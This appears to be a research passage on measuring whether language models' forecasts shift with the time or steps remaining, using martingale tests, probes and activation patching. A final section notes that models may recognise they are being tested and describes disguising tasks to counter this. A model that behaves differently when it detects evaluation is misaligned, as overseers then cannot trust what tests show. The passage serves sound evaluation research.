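One surprising change can't prove a forecaster incoherent. Vovk shows that for any series of forecasts that rules nothing out, and any outcomes, some hidden information could have justified every change. Many forecasts of the same outcome don't solve this problem. If an event has a 40% chance of happening, someone who repeatedly bets against it will lose every bet 40% of the time, so a hundred forecasts of that event don't count as a hundred independent tests.

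A forecaster can pass both tests even if all its forecasts are biased. Suppose it adds ten percentage points to every forecast in the two-coin example. It starts at 35% and moves to 60% or 10% after the first coin, with equal chance. The average is still 35%, and the movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625, so the forecaster passes. Comparing its forecasts with outcomes reveals the error, because events given 60% happen only half the time.

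Training length could produce this kind of constant bias. If short training episodes made every forecast ten points too high, a martingale test on the forecasts alone would not detect the bias, but a comparison of matched systems would.

*Martingale Score* can also miss a bias that appears only near the end. It fits a straight line to predict the change in a forecast from the earlier forecast, and uses the line's slope as the score. If a system raises every forecast by five percentage points at the last step, the slope is zero and the bias appears only in the line's constant term of 0.05, which the score doesn't include.

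Random variation in answers causes the opposite problem: it can make a rational forecaster fail the test. If one reading is too high by chance, the next will usually be lower, which looks like a correction of an overreaction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds an average of 0.02 to the movement at each step. Over ten steps that adds 0.2, close to the total movement of 0.25 expected from a rational forecast that starts at 50% and continues until the event resolves.

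Akke and colleagues checked this with a simulated forecaster that updated perfectly but whose beliefs they could read only with noise. The usual slope was −0.035, which wrongly indicated overreaction. They corrected this by predicting the change from the reading one step earlier, because its error is independent of the errors in the two readings being compared. The slope was then 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

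After these corrections, Akke and colleagues still found that language models overreacted to data. *Martingale Score* found the opposite in other tasks, where models' reasoning tended to reinforce their initial opinions. The difference may come from the tasks, since Akke and colleagues gave the models new experimental results at every step.

### Look for the time remaining inside the model

A *probe* is a simple program that researchers train to predict something, such as the number of steps remaining, from a network's internal activity. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if a probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily accessible form. The network still may not use that information to make forecasts.

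In the bracket experiments by Newman and colleagues, the networks trained to predict the end of a string arranged their internal states by position in the string. On strings much longer than any in training, those states moved outside their usual range, and the networks began to make mistakes. Networks that weren't trained to predict the end tracked position much less. Comparing the two kinds of network gives stronger evidence than a successful probe of one network, but it doesn't directly show that the position information caused the mistakes.

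Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues looked for similar information in three language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and trained probes to identify which part each word came from. Accuracy was 27% to 36%, compared with 10% for random guessing. It fell to between 13% and 25% on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, which was not in the probes' training data.

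Probes that seem to measure progress toward an answer may instead detect word position and typical length. If most solutions take about 5,000 tokens, a model at token 4,500 is probably in the last tenth, whether or not it is close to solving the problem. *UPAIR* (2026) tries to separate progress from text production by measuring how much a model's internal states are still changing. This might distinguish a model that is still working from one that has stalled, but it doesn't identify how many steps remain.

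Being able to read information from a network doesn't show that training put it there. In the bandit tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, the states of untrained networks often matched those of the Bayesian solution about as closely as the states of trained networks did. The researchers suspect that a large random network simply records all its inputs. Anyone using a probe for k should therefore also try it on an untrained copy of the network.

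A network can also use k for something other than its forecasts, such as estimating its future score.

To find out whether the forecasts depend on the information, researchers have to change it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes *activation patching*, in which researchers copy an internal state from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. For example, suppose the weather program gives 30% with ten steps remaining and 45% with no steps remaining, on the same evidence. A researcher could identify the part of the internal state that represents the time remaining and copy it from the second run into the first. If the forecast then rises toward 45%, the program uses that part.

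Copying the whole state would prove little, because that state may already contain the 45% forecast. Any disruption might also change the answer. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) controls for disruption in models that reason for a set number of internal steps. It replaces one internal state and compares the effect with that of a random change of the same size at the same step. A test for horizon dependence needs the same comparison.

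### Results that look like horizon dependence

The correct answer to a question such as "Will it rain before the contest ends?" depends on the deadline. The experimenter should therefore ask about a fixed period, such as the next 24 hours, and choose the contest's length at random before collecting any evidence, so that the length provides no information about the weather.

Different descriptions of the same situation can also change a model's answer, as they did for the Claude models in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. An experimenter should therefore express each value of k in several ways and check that the effect appears in all of them.

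Late steps differ from early ones for reasons unrelated to the time remaining. Mikulik and colleagues found that partly trained networks improved at some steps of an episode before others, so stopping training early could leave forecasts less accurate at particular steps. Akke and colleagues found that language models' beliefs changed most after the first batch of results. In Hathidara's household tasks, the step number alone predicted success better than the untrained agent's confidence did. Comparing answers at the same step in episodes of different lengths removes these differences.

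Vovk notes that a forecaster with limited computing power may keep revising its probabilities as it processes what it already knows, even if no new evidence arrives. If a model has reasoned for longer by the last step, a change in its forecast may come from that extra reasoning.

A model may recognize that it is being tested. A prompt about two slot machines resembles many textbook problems, so the model could repeat a familiar answer instead of working one out. A conspicuous statement that "one forecast remains" could also suggest that the experimenter expects the answer to change. Akke and colleagues disguised some of their chemistry tasks by replacing the ingredients with cars, trees and animals, and shuffled the labels between runs. Experimenters could do the same with slot machines, for instance by replacing them with suppliers whose delivery records are unknown.

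Giving the model a false count of the time remaining is especially likely to reveal that it is being tested, because the transcript may contradict the count. A safer check is to change the real limit in an ordinary task and let the model learn about it in the usual way. If the model's predictions shift when the prompt announces the last step but not when an ordinary countdown reaches it, the announcement is a more likely cause than the time remaining.
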